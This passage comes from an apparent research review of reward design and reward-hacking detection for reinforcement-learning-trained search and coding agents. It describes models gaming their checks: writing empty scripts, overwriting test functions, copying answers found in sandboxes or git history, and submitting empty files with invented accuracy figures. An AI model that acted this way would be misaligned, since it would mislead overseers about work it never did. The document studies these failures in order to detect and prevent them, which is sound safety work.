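| Exact match | A copied phrase that happens to be the whole key | "London" when the key is "London, England" |
| F1 | A short list of possible answers | A right answer with an explanation or a caveat |
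| Length limit | A passage cut to fit | An answer that needs several names or conditions |
| Negative criterion in a rubric | A passage with a few words changed | The exact wording of a law or a definition |
| Copy penalty | A query with one trivial change | A query that already worked |

Shi and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how often exact match rejects good answers. A seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 40.8% under exact match and 44.3% under containment, and AutoRefine scored 45.5% and 48.6%. In each case, about three answers in every hundred contained the key along with other words. Some of these were presumably good answers in full sentences. Exact match could reject more good answers than this gap suggests, because containment also rejects correct answers that use a different name or date format. Accepting several versions of the key, as Sun and colleagues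 do when they evaluate their models, reduces the number of correct answers rejected without rewarding long answers.

The same comparison is an easy test for padding. If a model had learned to paste whole passages into its answers, its containment score would be far higher than its exact-match score. A gap of three points suggests that neither of these models had learned to do this.

None of these projects tested a length limit on answers as a remedy for copying. A limit of ten words would stop a model from pasting a 50-word passage, but it would also cut off a correct list of a film's main cast. A designer could set the limit for each question based on the length of its reference answer. This would work for short factual answers, but long research reports have no reference answer.

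A rubric can be more flexible because it can forbid long unmarked copying while allowing quotations. The model could then put quotation marks around everything it copies, so the judge would also have to decide whether each quotation was needed. This is harder than spotting copied text because the answer depends on the subject. A report on a court case may need to quote a whole paragraph of the judgment, but a report on the weather almost never needs to quote that much of a forecast.

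## Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

A model that copies a page, runs an empty script or repeats a search can sometimes collect an auxiliary reward even though its answer is wrong. A correctness gate is meant to prevent this by giving auxiliary rewards only to the extent that the final answer is right. The gate reduces a model's incentive to sacrifice accuracy for easier rewards, but the model may still do so. The gate also doesn't stop a model from collecting auxiliary rewards for useless behaviour when its answer is right.

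Several projects have compared gated and ungated rewards, and the gated version usually did better. However, most of these comparisons appear to be single runs, and the most detailed account comes from a self-published book.

### How a sum of rewards can lower accuracy

If F1 is the score for the answer, and aux is the total of the auxiliary rewards minus the penalties, the usual sum is

reward = F1 + aux

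Suppose one attempt searches tidily but gives a completely wrong answer, and earns an aux of 0.4. Another gives a partly right answer with an F1 of 0.3 and earns no aux. Training favours the wrong answer because it scores higher overall.

The same trade can happen gradually across many questions. A habit that raises aux by 0.1 and lowers the average F1 by 0.07 increases the total reward. Searching tidily is often easier to learn than answering hard questions, so aux can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall. When every attempt at a question is wrong, aux alone determines the update, as in the earlier example with a 0.1 bonus.

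### Five rewards for one search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the fullest account of this problem. The agent was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma first rewarded only correct answers, but accuracy levelled off at around step 2,000 and the model often answered from memory. Verma then switched to a five-term reward to encourage better searching.

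| Term | Effect on the reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Raises it | Word overlap between the answer and the key |
| Grounding | Raises it | Word overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages |
| Cost | Lowers it | Number of tool calls |
| Redundancy | Lowers it | Similar or duplicate queries |
| Invalid actions | Lowers it | Malformed tool calls |

With the five terms added together, training went as follows.

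| Step | Training reward | Held-out exact match | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding was improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding was about 88%, with about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses grew so long that the software cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

The model made one query per question, which suggests that it had learned to search little, although Verma writes that it had learned to search a lot. The cost and redundancy terms discourage a second search, which questions that combine several facts often need. The grounding term rewards an answer made of words from the first search's results. Searching once and copying a phrase from the results would therefore score well on all three terms. This is only an inference, because Verma doesn't break down the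 training reward of 0.50 by term.

Without that breakdown, other explanations are possible. The training reward and the held-out score come from different questions, so some of the fall in exact match could be overfitting. Answers may also have become wordier, and extra words lower an answer's F1 score slightly but reduce its exact-match score to zero.

The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of test questions. Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. If these two averages came from six datasets of that size, the fall of 6.9 points is about 1.7 standard errors, and chance could account for a good part of it. With 500 questions per dataset, the fall would be far too large to be due to chance.

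The collapse at step 1,302 is a separate event, because the training reward fell along with accuracy, whereas a model that has found a shortcut should keep its reward high. The second collapse came after the length limit had doubled, so a tight limit wasn't the only cause. Verma concludes that the additive reward was to blame.

A later test by Verma casts doubt on this, because a run with the additive reward did not collapse, although its results were worse than with the gate. That run presumably used Clip-Cov, a restriction on updates that is meant to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform, since Verma lists removing Clip-Cov as a separate test. The original run may have collapsed because it lacked such a restriction.

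Verma doesn't report the number of random seeds in the chapters on this agent. Elsewhere in the book, Verma calculates that establishing a five-point difference between two methods requires 16 seeds per method, and warns that a single seed can't support a claim about stability. By that standard, the timeline is a useful case report and fits the arithmetic of additive rewards, but it doesn't prove that the additive reward caused the decline.

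### What the gate changes

Verma's solution was to multiply aux by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · aux

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Over this range σ only moves between 0.5 and 0.73, so the gate depends mostly on the plain F1 that multiplies it. Multiplying aux by F1 alone would give nearly the same reward.

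The table compares the sum and this gate with a hard gate, which adds aux only if F1 is exactly 1.

| Attempt | Sum | Verma's gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, aux 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| Right, aux 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partly right (F1 0.3), aux 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Partly right (F1 0.3), aux 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, aux 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, aux −1.5 | −1.50 | 0 | 0 |
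| Right, aux −1.5 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

Under either gate, the partly right answer with no auxiliary reward now gets a higher total reward than the wrong answer with an auxiliary reward of 0.4. If all eight attempts at a question have an F1 of 0, they all get a total reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update, so the model can't learn to collect auxiliary rewards on questions it always fails.

A wrong answer can still have an F1 above 0. "Wilhelm Wundt" scores 0.5 when the correct answer is his father, Maximilian Wundt, and that score sets the gate to 0.31. With an aux of 0.4, the wrong answer receives a reward of 0.62.

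Verma claims that under the gate a model can no longer trade correctness for behavioural rewards. It still can, at a higher price. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, the model is right with probability q, and its right answers earn an aux of a. Its average reward is

q × (1 + 0.73a)

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model that is right 40% of the time and gets no auxiliary reward averages 0.40. If it changes its habits so that it is right only 35% of the time, but each right answer earns an extra 0.4 in auxiliary reward, its average rises to 0.49. The model is then rewarded more for being less accurate, even though wrong answers still earn nothing.

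Under the sum, a gain of 0.07 in aux would make up for the fall in accuracy from 26.8% to 19.9%. Under the gate, a model that started with no aux would need to earn about 0.47 in aux on its right answers. The gate therefore makes a model much less likely to trade accuracy for aux, but a designer still has to keep aux small compared with the reward for a right answer.

### Smooth and hard gates

GRPO does not need a differentiable reward, because it differentiates only the model's probabilities and uses the reward only as a number when computing the advantage. Verma's argument that the smooth gate is better because it keeps the reward differentiable therefore does not apply. Verma also argues that the sudden jump of a hard gate makes updates unstable, but models train without difficulty on exact match, which is at least as abrupt.

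A smooth gate can still help by separating attempts in the same group. Suppose none of the eight attempts is fully right, but four have an F1 of 0.3, and two of those four have an aux of 0.4. The smooth gate gives those two a reward of 0.37 and the other two 0.30, while the hard gate gives all four 0.30. Whether the extra signal is useful depends on what produced the F1 of 0.3, which could be a right answer inside a long sentence or a wrong name that shares a word with the answer key.

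*H²R* (2026) compared the options on mathematics problems instead of tool use. Under its hard gate, a wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns 0.6 plus a bonus that rises with the process score, reaching its maximum of 0.4 at a score of 4. The "hacking rate" below is the share of wrong responses with a process score of at least 3.

| Gate | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
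| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The order is consistent with the idea that rewarding the process in wrong answers does harm, and it counts against the idea that a smooth gate trains better. The differences in accuracy may be tiny, though. All three figures are multiples of 1/46, which suggests a test of 46 questions, where the hard gate beat the soft one by two questions. The hacking rate of exactly zero is also odd, because even a model with no reason to cheat should sometimes take three good steps and then make a mistake.

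### Penalties that disappear when the answer is wrong

The gate multiplies all of aux, so it removes penalties as well as bonuses from wrong answers. A model that sends twenty duplicate queries and then answers wrongly earns 0, the same as one that searches once and answers wrongly. On questions the model always fails, nothing discourages it from wasting calls.

For a call penalty this is partly an advantage, since a flat penalty teaches the model to stop searching on the questions it can't yet answer. Tang and colleagues get the same protection by applying their search penalty only to fully correct answers. But under their rule, a fully correct answer can score lower than a nearly correct one. If each unneeded search subtracted 0.05, a perfect answer with three of them would score 0.85, while an answer with an F1 of 0.9 would keep its 0.9 however often the model had searched.

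Penalties for malformed calls or unsafe actions should apply even when the answer is wrong. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma keeps penalties for invalid actions, unsafe actions and loops outside the gate, and gates only extras such as efficiency. *LexiHorizon* (2026) uses a similar design for search. A language model grades the answer on five levels from 0 to 1, and this grade multiplies a capped bonus for search effort. Separate penalties cover malformed and repetitive attempts.

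Penalties that apply whether or not the answer is right can still teach a model to avoid its tools on questions it always fails, so they should target specific faults, not tool use in general.

Gated penalties can also grow too large. A right answer scores 1 + 0.73 × aux, so once aux is below about −1.37, it scores less than a completely wrong answer, which always gets 0. If each call subtracted 0.1 from aux with no limit on the total, 14 calls would be enough to cause this. A right answer scores less than a half-right answer with no aux once its own aux is below about −0.68.

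*Search-G1* (2026) avoids this by limiting the deduction in advance. The first search carries no penalty, and a model that searches more than once gets the same fixed deduction regardless of the number of searches. The rule ensures that every right answer scores higher than every wrong answer, and every wrong answer scores higher than an invalid output. GRPO's scaling preserves this order within a group, so the advantages rank the same way. The drawback is that four searches, the most the setup allows, are penalised no more than two.

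### Useless behaviour on right answers

Rewarding a behaviour only when the answer is right doesn't ensure that the behaviour contributed to the answer. CodeDance adopted a bonus from DeepEyes that was conditional on a right answer, and the model still added a script containing only a comment.

Verma's grounding term has the same weakness, since a right answer from memory earns it in full whenever the retrieved page happens to agree.

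This matters most on easy questions, because the gate protects groups in which every answer is wrong but not groups in which every answer is right.

*Search-G1* tries to deal with this by adding a different kind of gate. For a right answer that followed a search, the bonus depends on

reliance on the evidence × need for retrieval

The product is large only if the answer depends on the evidence and the model does poorly on the question without searching. If the model already knows that Britney Spears was born in McComb, the second factor is small and the model gets little reward for searching. Rewarding the product is closer to what a designer wants than rewarding any search followed by a right answer, though it depends on measuring both factors well.

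### Results with and without a gate

Verma made four complete tests of the gated reward's structure, but reports them mostly as descriptions without scores.

| Change to the reward or training | Reported result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls; stopped at about step 600 |
| Additive reward, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate without Clip-Cov | Survived, but zigzagged and got worse on multi-step questions |
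| Gate with a constant value | The worst of the four |

The last result is hard to reconcile with Verma's explanation. A constant gate doesn't depend on the answer, so it amounts to an additive reward with different weights. If it did worse than the ordinary additive reward, either the weights matter a good deal or the results vary a lot between runs. Verma argues that changing the weights only moves the exploit, and interprets the result as evidence that a gate has to adapt.

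The tests that removed one auxiliary term at a time were not finished. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at around step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term at around step 250, and the run without the redundancy term hadn't started. So there is no good evidence that the agent needed all five terms.

Verma also tried scaling each reward term separately before combining them, which gives a redundancy penalty as much influence as correctness. None of the four variants beat the gated reward, but one was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results don't show much about whether separate scaling works.

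The gated agent didn't keep improving either. Its best result came at step 750 on a small test, and its responses later got worse. Two evaluations of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave conflicting averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma acknowledges the conflict but doesn't resolve it. The additive reward reached 26.8% at step 500, which falls between the two averages, so it's unclear from these results how much the gate helped.

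Two other projects provide more direct comparisons. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trained a medical search agent, first added a format score to every attempt. Formatting improved steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. When the format score counted only for fully correct answers, both rose together. The change to the reward is the only difference described, so this is better evidence for the gate than Verma's timeline. But it is only one pair of training curves, which can't support the project's broader claim that reinforcement learning will always exploit the weakest signal.

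*OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to use tools when judging other models' long answers, and rewarded tool use only when the final judgement was correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgement, and too little when only the judgement was rewarded. This is the clearest sign that a bonus conditional on correctness can encourage tool use without the excess that an unconditional bonus causes. *OpenReward* does not claim that this condition eliminates reward hacking.

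The lazy searching conflicts with the question-answering studies, where outcome rewards mostly made models search more. The difference may arise because correct judgments are easier to guess. A model choosing the better of two answers would be right half the time without any evidence, whereas a guess at a singer's birthplace is almost always wrong.

### Multiplying the parts of a score

The parts of a single score can also be multiplied together. According to *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), search agents commonly train on the answer's F1 multiplied by a format score of 0 or 1. A well-formed wrong answer then scores zero, whereas a weighted sum would give it some credit, but a perfect answer with one missing format marker also scores zero.

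Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, used a longer product to train an assistant for financial advisers. The assistant had to choose among 20 tools, such as one that returns a client's holdings. Its correctness score is

correctness = valid tool names × share of required tools called × accuracy of the parameters

The first factor is 0 if the model invents any tool name and 1 otherwise. If the model needs two tools but calls only one, with perfect parameters, it scores 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Because the factors are multiplied, a model that invents a tool name scores 0 however good the rest is. Averaging the three factors would give it up to 0.67, so good parameters could partly make up for the invented name.

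This differs from Verma's gate in two ways. The score concerns the tool calls and not the final answer, so a model could make every call correctly and then ignore the results. And Liu still adds correctness to the other terms:

reward = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

The format score is 0 or 1. The compliance score is −10 if the response breaks a regulatory rule and 0 otherwise, and the other terms combined cannot offset that penalty. The efficiency score is 1 for the ideal number of steps and falls to 0 at twice that number.

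The outer sum lets a high score on one component offset a low score on another, which the product was meant to prevent. An attempt that calls one real but irrelevant tool, when the task needed one different tool, scores 2, with 0 for correctness and 1 each for format and efficiency. An attempt that makes every required call correctly but takes twice the ideal number of steps also scores 2, with 1 each for format and correctness and 0 for efficiency.

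The published efficiency formula has a further problem:

efficiency = max(0, 1 − (steps − ideal steps) / ideal steps)

The efficiency score rises above 1 when the model takes fewer steps than the ideal. If a task needs four calls in four steps and the model correctly makes two of them and stops, it gets 0.5 for correctness and 1.5 for efficiency, for a total of 2, the same as if it had finished. Liu gives the efficiency score a range of 0 to 1, so the software presumably caps it, in which case stopping early lowers the total by half a point.

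The table compares the multiplicative score with the alternatives on 500 questions from the assistant's users. All the models were versions of Qwen3-14B, and the figures predate a final round of training on regulatory compliance.

| Training | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 38% | 68% |
| Reward for success or failure | 21% | 82% |
| Detailed reward, correctness factors added | 22% | 80% |
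| Detailed reward, correctness factors multiplied | 15% | 88% |

The detailed reward did no better than a plain reward for success or failure when its factors were added, but when they were multiplied, the model completed 40 more tasks out of 500, which is more than the choice of questions would explain. Liu attributes the difference to the additive score letting the model offset wrong tools with good parameters. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't break down the errors of the model trained on the additive score by type, which would show whether this happened.

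Liu reports no repeated runs, works alone, and cannot release the test because it contains private data. The results are also inconsistent, because the paper analyses 200 failures on the test but the finished model failed only 45 of the 500 questions (9%). The comparison supports multiplying factors that all have to be right, but someone else needs to repeat it.

Like any strict gate, the product gives no signal when every attempt scores 0. Liu first trained the model on 4,200 example transcripts, and 45% of its attempts scored above 0 when reinforcement learning began. Verma similarly warns that the F1 gate can't teach good searching to a model that almost never gets anything right.

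### The case for rewarding only the answer

The simplest way to stop a model from collecting auxiliary rewards is to reward only the outcome. There are then no weights to tune, and a comment-only script or a duplicate query earns nothing. Several of the mathematics projects trained capable models this way, and Zhao and colleagues did the same with search agents.

Verma presents the agent's early plateau as evidence that an outcome reward isn't enough. But the agent had too few turns to finish many multi-step questions, and raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 points. Jin and colleagues also used an outcome reward alone to train the baseline that the agent failed to beat, a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 model.

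The Search-R1 baseline also stayed ahead overall. It averaged 33.9% over six benchmarks in Verma's main comparison, while Verma's best checkpoints averaged 28.2%, though Search-R1 trained with batches about eight times as large. Verma credits the gated reward with the agent's wins on TriviaQA (61.1%) and Natural Questions (33.3%). However, these scores match those from an earlier experiment that only rewrote the description of the search tool, so they may not come from the gated reward.

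Another argument for using several rewards is that they keep training going when one of them stops varying. Verma gives this as the reason the agent trained on F1 alone collapsed into repeated tool calls while the gated agent did not. With a gate, the other rewards can only help in this way when some answers are at least partly right. They help most when all the answers are right, but that is also when the model can most easily learn to add behaviour that earns reward without improving the answers.

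Designers therefore have good reason to start with an outcome reward, and to check turn limits and tool descriptions before adding other rewards. An auxiliary reward makes more sense when they want something the answer key can't measure, such as references a user can check. Keeping that reward small and giving it only for correct answers limits how much accuracy the model can give up to earn more reward. To avoid also rewarding tool calls that don't affect the answer, designers have to make the reward depend on whether the answer used what the tool returned.

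## How shortcuts are detected, in training and in released models

A model's training reward can rise steadily because the model is learning a shortcut, so developers need measurements that aren't part of the reward to detect it. During training, they can test the model on new questions, switch off a tool, count particular actions and read rollouts. Outside researchers can test released models by setting traps in test environments. OpenAI has also tried to predict, before people use a model, how often it will misbehave.

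### Four measurements during training

The easiest check is to compare the training reward with held-out accuracy. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, as happened with Verma's search agent, the model is probably earning reward for something other than right answers. Verma advises then examining each part of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour. The test set must also be large, because the ranking in one of Verma's small evaluations changed when the evaluation was enlarged.

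This comparison detects only shortcuts that lower accuracy. The comment-only script in CodeDance came after a right answer, so held-out accuracy would not have revealed it. The comparison also fails if the same faulty grader marks the held-out questions, because the shortcut then raises held-out accuracy too.

Grading each answer twice helps with a faulty grader. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems, built by a nonprofit research group, in which each program goes through a checker with a known loophole and a secure one. The measure of hacking is

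gap = reward from the exploitable checker − reward from the secure checker

A rising gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the loophole. However, a genuine but buggy solution also produces a gap if the exploitable checker has too few tests to catch the bug. Many of the apparent hacks in the training run that EleutherAI plotted were solutions of this kind.

Running the trained model without its tool shows how much its accuracy depends on the tool overall. Suppose a search agent answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly with search and 590 without. The difference of 10 could mean that search has little effect, or that it corrected 60 answers while misleading pages spoiled 50 others. A large drop is ambiguous too, because a model trained to expect search results may do badly without them even on questions it could once answer from memory. Neither result shows whether a particular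 call mattered. That requires the counterfactual test.

Counting works when developers already know what to look for. Counting duplicate calls, for example, would have caught OpenPipe's email agent but would miss a model that rewords each query.

Reading rollouts is the best way to find a shortcut that nobody expected, but finding a rare one means reading many rollouts. If a behaviour occurs in a share r of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1%, reading 50 rollouts gives about a 40% chance and reading 300 gives about 95%. Software can help choose which rollouts to read. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracked how often a model's reasoning contained words related to hacking, although a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it.

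| Shortcut | Most direct measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Accuracy on facts that changed after the model's training data ends | Skipped searches where memory is still right |
| Repeated calls | Count of duplicate queries | Rewordings |
| Decorative calls | Answers after the tool's result is altered | Checks that would matter only if the result disagreed |
| Empty code | Share of scripts with no working statement | Trivial scripts such as `print(400)` |
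| Invented outputs | Comparison of the transcript with the software's record of real calls | Real calls described falsely |
| Copied text | Containment score minus exact-match score | Copies of a short passage that is the whole answer |

### What would show that a fix worked

To show that a change to the reward removed a shortcut, a designer needs a control run that differs only in the reward. The shortcut might have faded anyway, or something else that changed might have removed it. The designer also needs to count how often the shortcut occurs in both runs. CodeDance, for example, doesn't report this count for comment-only scripts.

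The designer also has to measure held-out accuracy in both runs, since a model that stops using tools altogether also stops making decorative calls. Then the designer has to repeat each run with several random seeds. If the old reward produces the shortcut in only half of all runs, a single clean run after the change is weak evidence, because the old reward would have given the same result half the time. If all three control runs show the shortcut and all three repaired runs don't, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 20.

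*Steering RL Training* (2025) comes close to an ideal experiment. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems and graded solutions by calling a function named `run_tests`. The model could replace the real tests by writing its own version of this function. This is tampering rather than a reward shortcut, but the same experimental design works for both.

The loophole was open in one set of control runs and closed in another, with three seeds for each condition. The hack rate was measured on test problems with the loophole open, and accuracy on problems without it. The tests also varied the function's name, in case the model had memorised only one.

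Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. After training with the loophole open, it passed only its own tests about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% after training with the loophole closed. Penalizing every hacked solution brought the rate back to about 0% without lowering accuracy. Discarding hacked solutions from training left a rate of 0.9%, but the model increasingly replaced the tests even when its solutions were correct, which would not show up in a count of successful hacks alone.

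Results also varied by seed. When the detector behind the penalty was wrong 10% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one of the three runs, and the average hack rate was 15%. A team that ran only one seed could have reported either a success or a failure. These perfect and near-perfect detectors relied on a full set of correct tests, which designers facing a real loophole often don't have.

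### When the sandbox contains the answer

Fixing some shortcuts requires changing the environment instead of the reward. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. In one set of tasks, CodeWorld, the agent had to write a software feature from a description and earned a reward of 1 only if its code passed all the tests.

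Some agents recovered finished versions of the code from leftover build folders, installed packages or parallel copies of the source in the environment. In SWE-bench tasks, where agents repair reported bugs, they used `git show` to retrieve the fix from the project's version history. In one early run, agents copied existing code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

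Stricter tests would not have helped, because the copied code was correct. Penalising the copying would have required recognising every route to that code. Zhang and colleagues instead removed the revealing history, the build folders and the extra copies, and protected the test files from changes. This is a sound remedy for the routes they found, but they report no comparable count of copying afterwards. They also report no rate from before training, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning increased the copying.

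The same project also had a problem that did come from the reward. A language model graded the office tasks and was too lenient about malformed tool calls. At step 93 of training, one attempt earned the full reward of 1.0 even though the software had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. By step 95, every office attempt in the batch contained rejected calls. Counting rejections would have revealed the problem while the grader was still giving full rewards.

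Zhang and colleagues needed three repairs to stabilize training. They first deducted 0.1 for each malformed call and restarted from step 70, but performance declined again at step 146. They then restarted from step 130 with shorter attempts, and training collapsed at step 187. Finally, they restarted from step 170 and ended any attempt at its first malformed call with a reward of zero. Training stayed stable until step 270. Both failed repairs had seemed to work for more than 50 steps, so a fix can't be trusted until it has lasted longer than they did. The third repair lasted longer, but in only one run.

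### Thirteen models on the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Outsiders usually can't see how a company trained its model, but they can test whether the released model takes shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an ICML paper, tested 13 models on tasks with an honest solution and at least one easier way to appear successful. The four task families cover data pipelines, searching logs for faults, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Each family has six steps, which a model can attempt separately or in chains.

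The models could run shell commands and Python, and read and write files. Their instructions didn't mention grading or monitoring. In one task, the model had to find the identifiers of certain failed requests in a 50-megabyte log. Filtering the log takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them in two. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

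Fixed rules classify each run from its log of commands and file accesses. They flag leaked answers, tampering, skipped steps, tricks that exploit the output format, answers tailored to visible tests, and attempts to disrupt grading. Thaman scores correctness separately, so a run can be correct and still count as an exploit. The harder versions take more work to solve honestly but have the same loopholes.

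| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
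| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All these models predate 2026, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rise on harder versions is more likely to hold for newer models, because every model shows it. It is consistent with shortcuts becoming more attractive as the honest solution takes longer. Successful honest attempts needed a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. A model with a rate of zero on easy tasks may therefore still take shortcuts on difficult ones.

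Exploits also suddenly became much more common once chains reached five steps. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer confirm its own work. Longer chains also give a model more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce a gradual rise.

These exploit rates are uncertain. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the rules had flagged and found three false alarms, then reviewed 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. But a sample of 50 could contain none even if the rules missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, and a miss rate that high would nearly double the overall exploit rate. Among models that show their reasoning, 28% of exploits came without any stated justification, so a monitor that looks for a justification would miss those exploits.

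Thaman then hardened the environments and measured each change alone and all of them together.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% |
| File names or codes randomised for each task | 5.2% |
| Every step verified | 4.4% |
| Answer files and other extra data removed | 4.1% |
| Grader isolated, with strict checks on output | 3.8% |
| All four changes | 0.8% |

The combined changes reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). The standard rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the models' standard rates in the earlier table, so this comparison presumably included some harder tasks. Because the same models were tested in both conditions, the result is good evidence that hardening works. But hardening works by removing opportunities, so a model that had copied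 an answer file would presumably do so again if another were available.

### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

The most striking comparison in the benchmark is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training concentrated on imitating good examples, exploited 0.6% of tasks. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, exploited 13.9%. The gap appears in all four task families. The published confidence intervals fit about 275 scored results per model, which would be roughly two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, far too large a difference to be chance. (The figures for individual families are less clear. V3's 0.4% on data pipelines would need over 200 results in that family, and the described sample has about 70.)

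This suggests, but doesn't prove, that reinforcement learning increases exploits, because the models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. Unlike R1-Zero, V3 was trained on many examples of how an assistant should behave. That difference, rather than reinforcement learning, could explain part of the gap. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational.

Other companies' models also have higher rates when they are trained more heavily for reasoning. OpenAI's rates range from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. These models differ in even more ways than the DeepSeek pair, and the pattern depends on how Thaman classifies them. For example, Thaman classifies Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more reasoning-oriented than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had more time to improve.

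EleutherAI's results suggest that training a model on exploitable problems is not always enough to make it learn reward hacking. The group tried to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and hints that made it possible to work out each one. It mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

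EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in less than 5%. The group suspects that hacking doesn't readily transfer from one problem to another in Qwen models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports results consistent with this, as the larger GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 both reliably learned to hack through reinforcement learning and continued in unfamiliar environments.

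In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests within about 100 steps, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is how often the model came across each exploit, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in a rollout. *Steering RL Training* had only one loophole to learn. With 256 rollouts per step and a starting rate of 0.09%, an attempt to exploit it should appear about once every four steps. If 26 equally common exploits shared that rate, each would appear about once every 110 steps.

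In the same experiment, reinforcement learning with the loophole closed produced almost no hacking. Reinforcement learning therefore leads to hacking only when the reward function rewards the exploit and the model finds it often enough to learn it. To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed to R1-Zero's rate, someone would have to train copies of one base model with and without it on the same tasks, then repeat the comparison with the loopholes closed.

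### Replaying conversations before a release

Benchmarks show what a model does when a shortcut is available, but not how often it takes shortcuts in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate this with deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an older model and cut each off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model labels it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the predicted rate of that misbehaviour in the new model, and the same grader checks real conversations after release.

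OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. To calculate a prediction's error, take the rate predicted by simulation and the rate observed in real use, and divide the larger by the smaller. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 6.7. The same grader produces both rates, so the error measures how well the simulation matches real use, not how accurate the grader's labels are.

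The predictions for GPT-5.4 are the strongest test because Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the real rates, although these predictions included a method change made after the model's release. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective.

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like its predecessor gave predictions about as good overall as the simulation's. The simulation was closer on only 11 of the 20 categories, though these included eight of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. The categories that change substantially matter most, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

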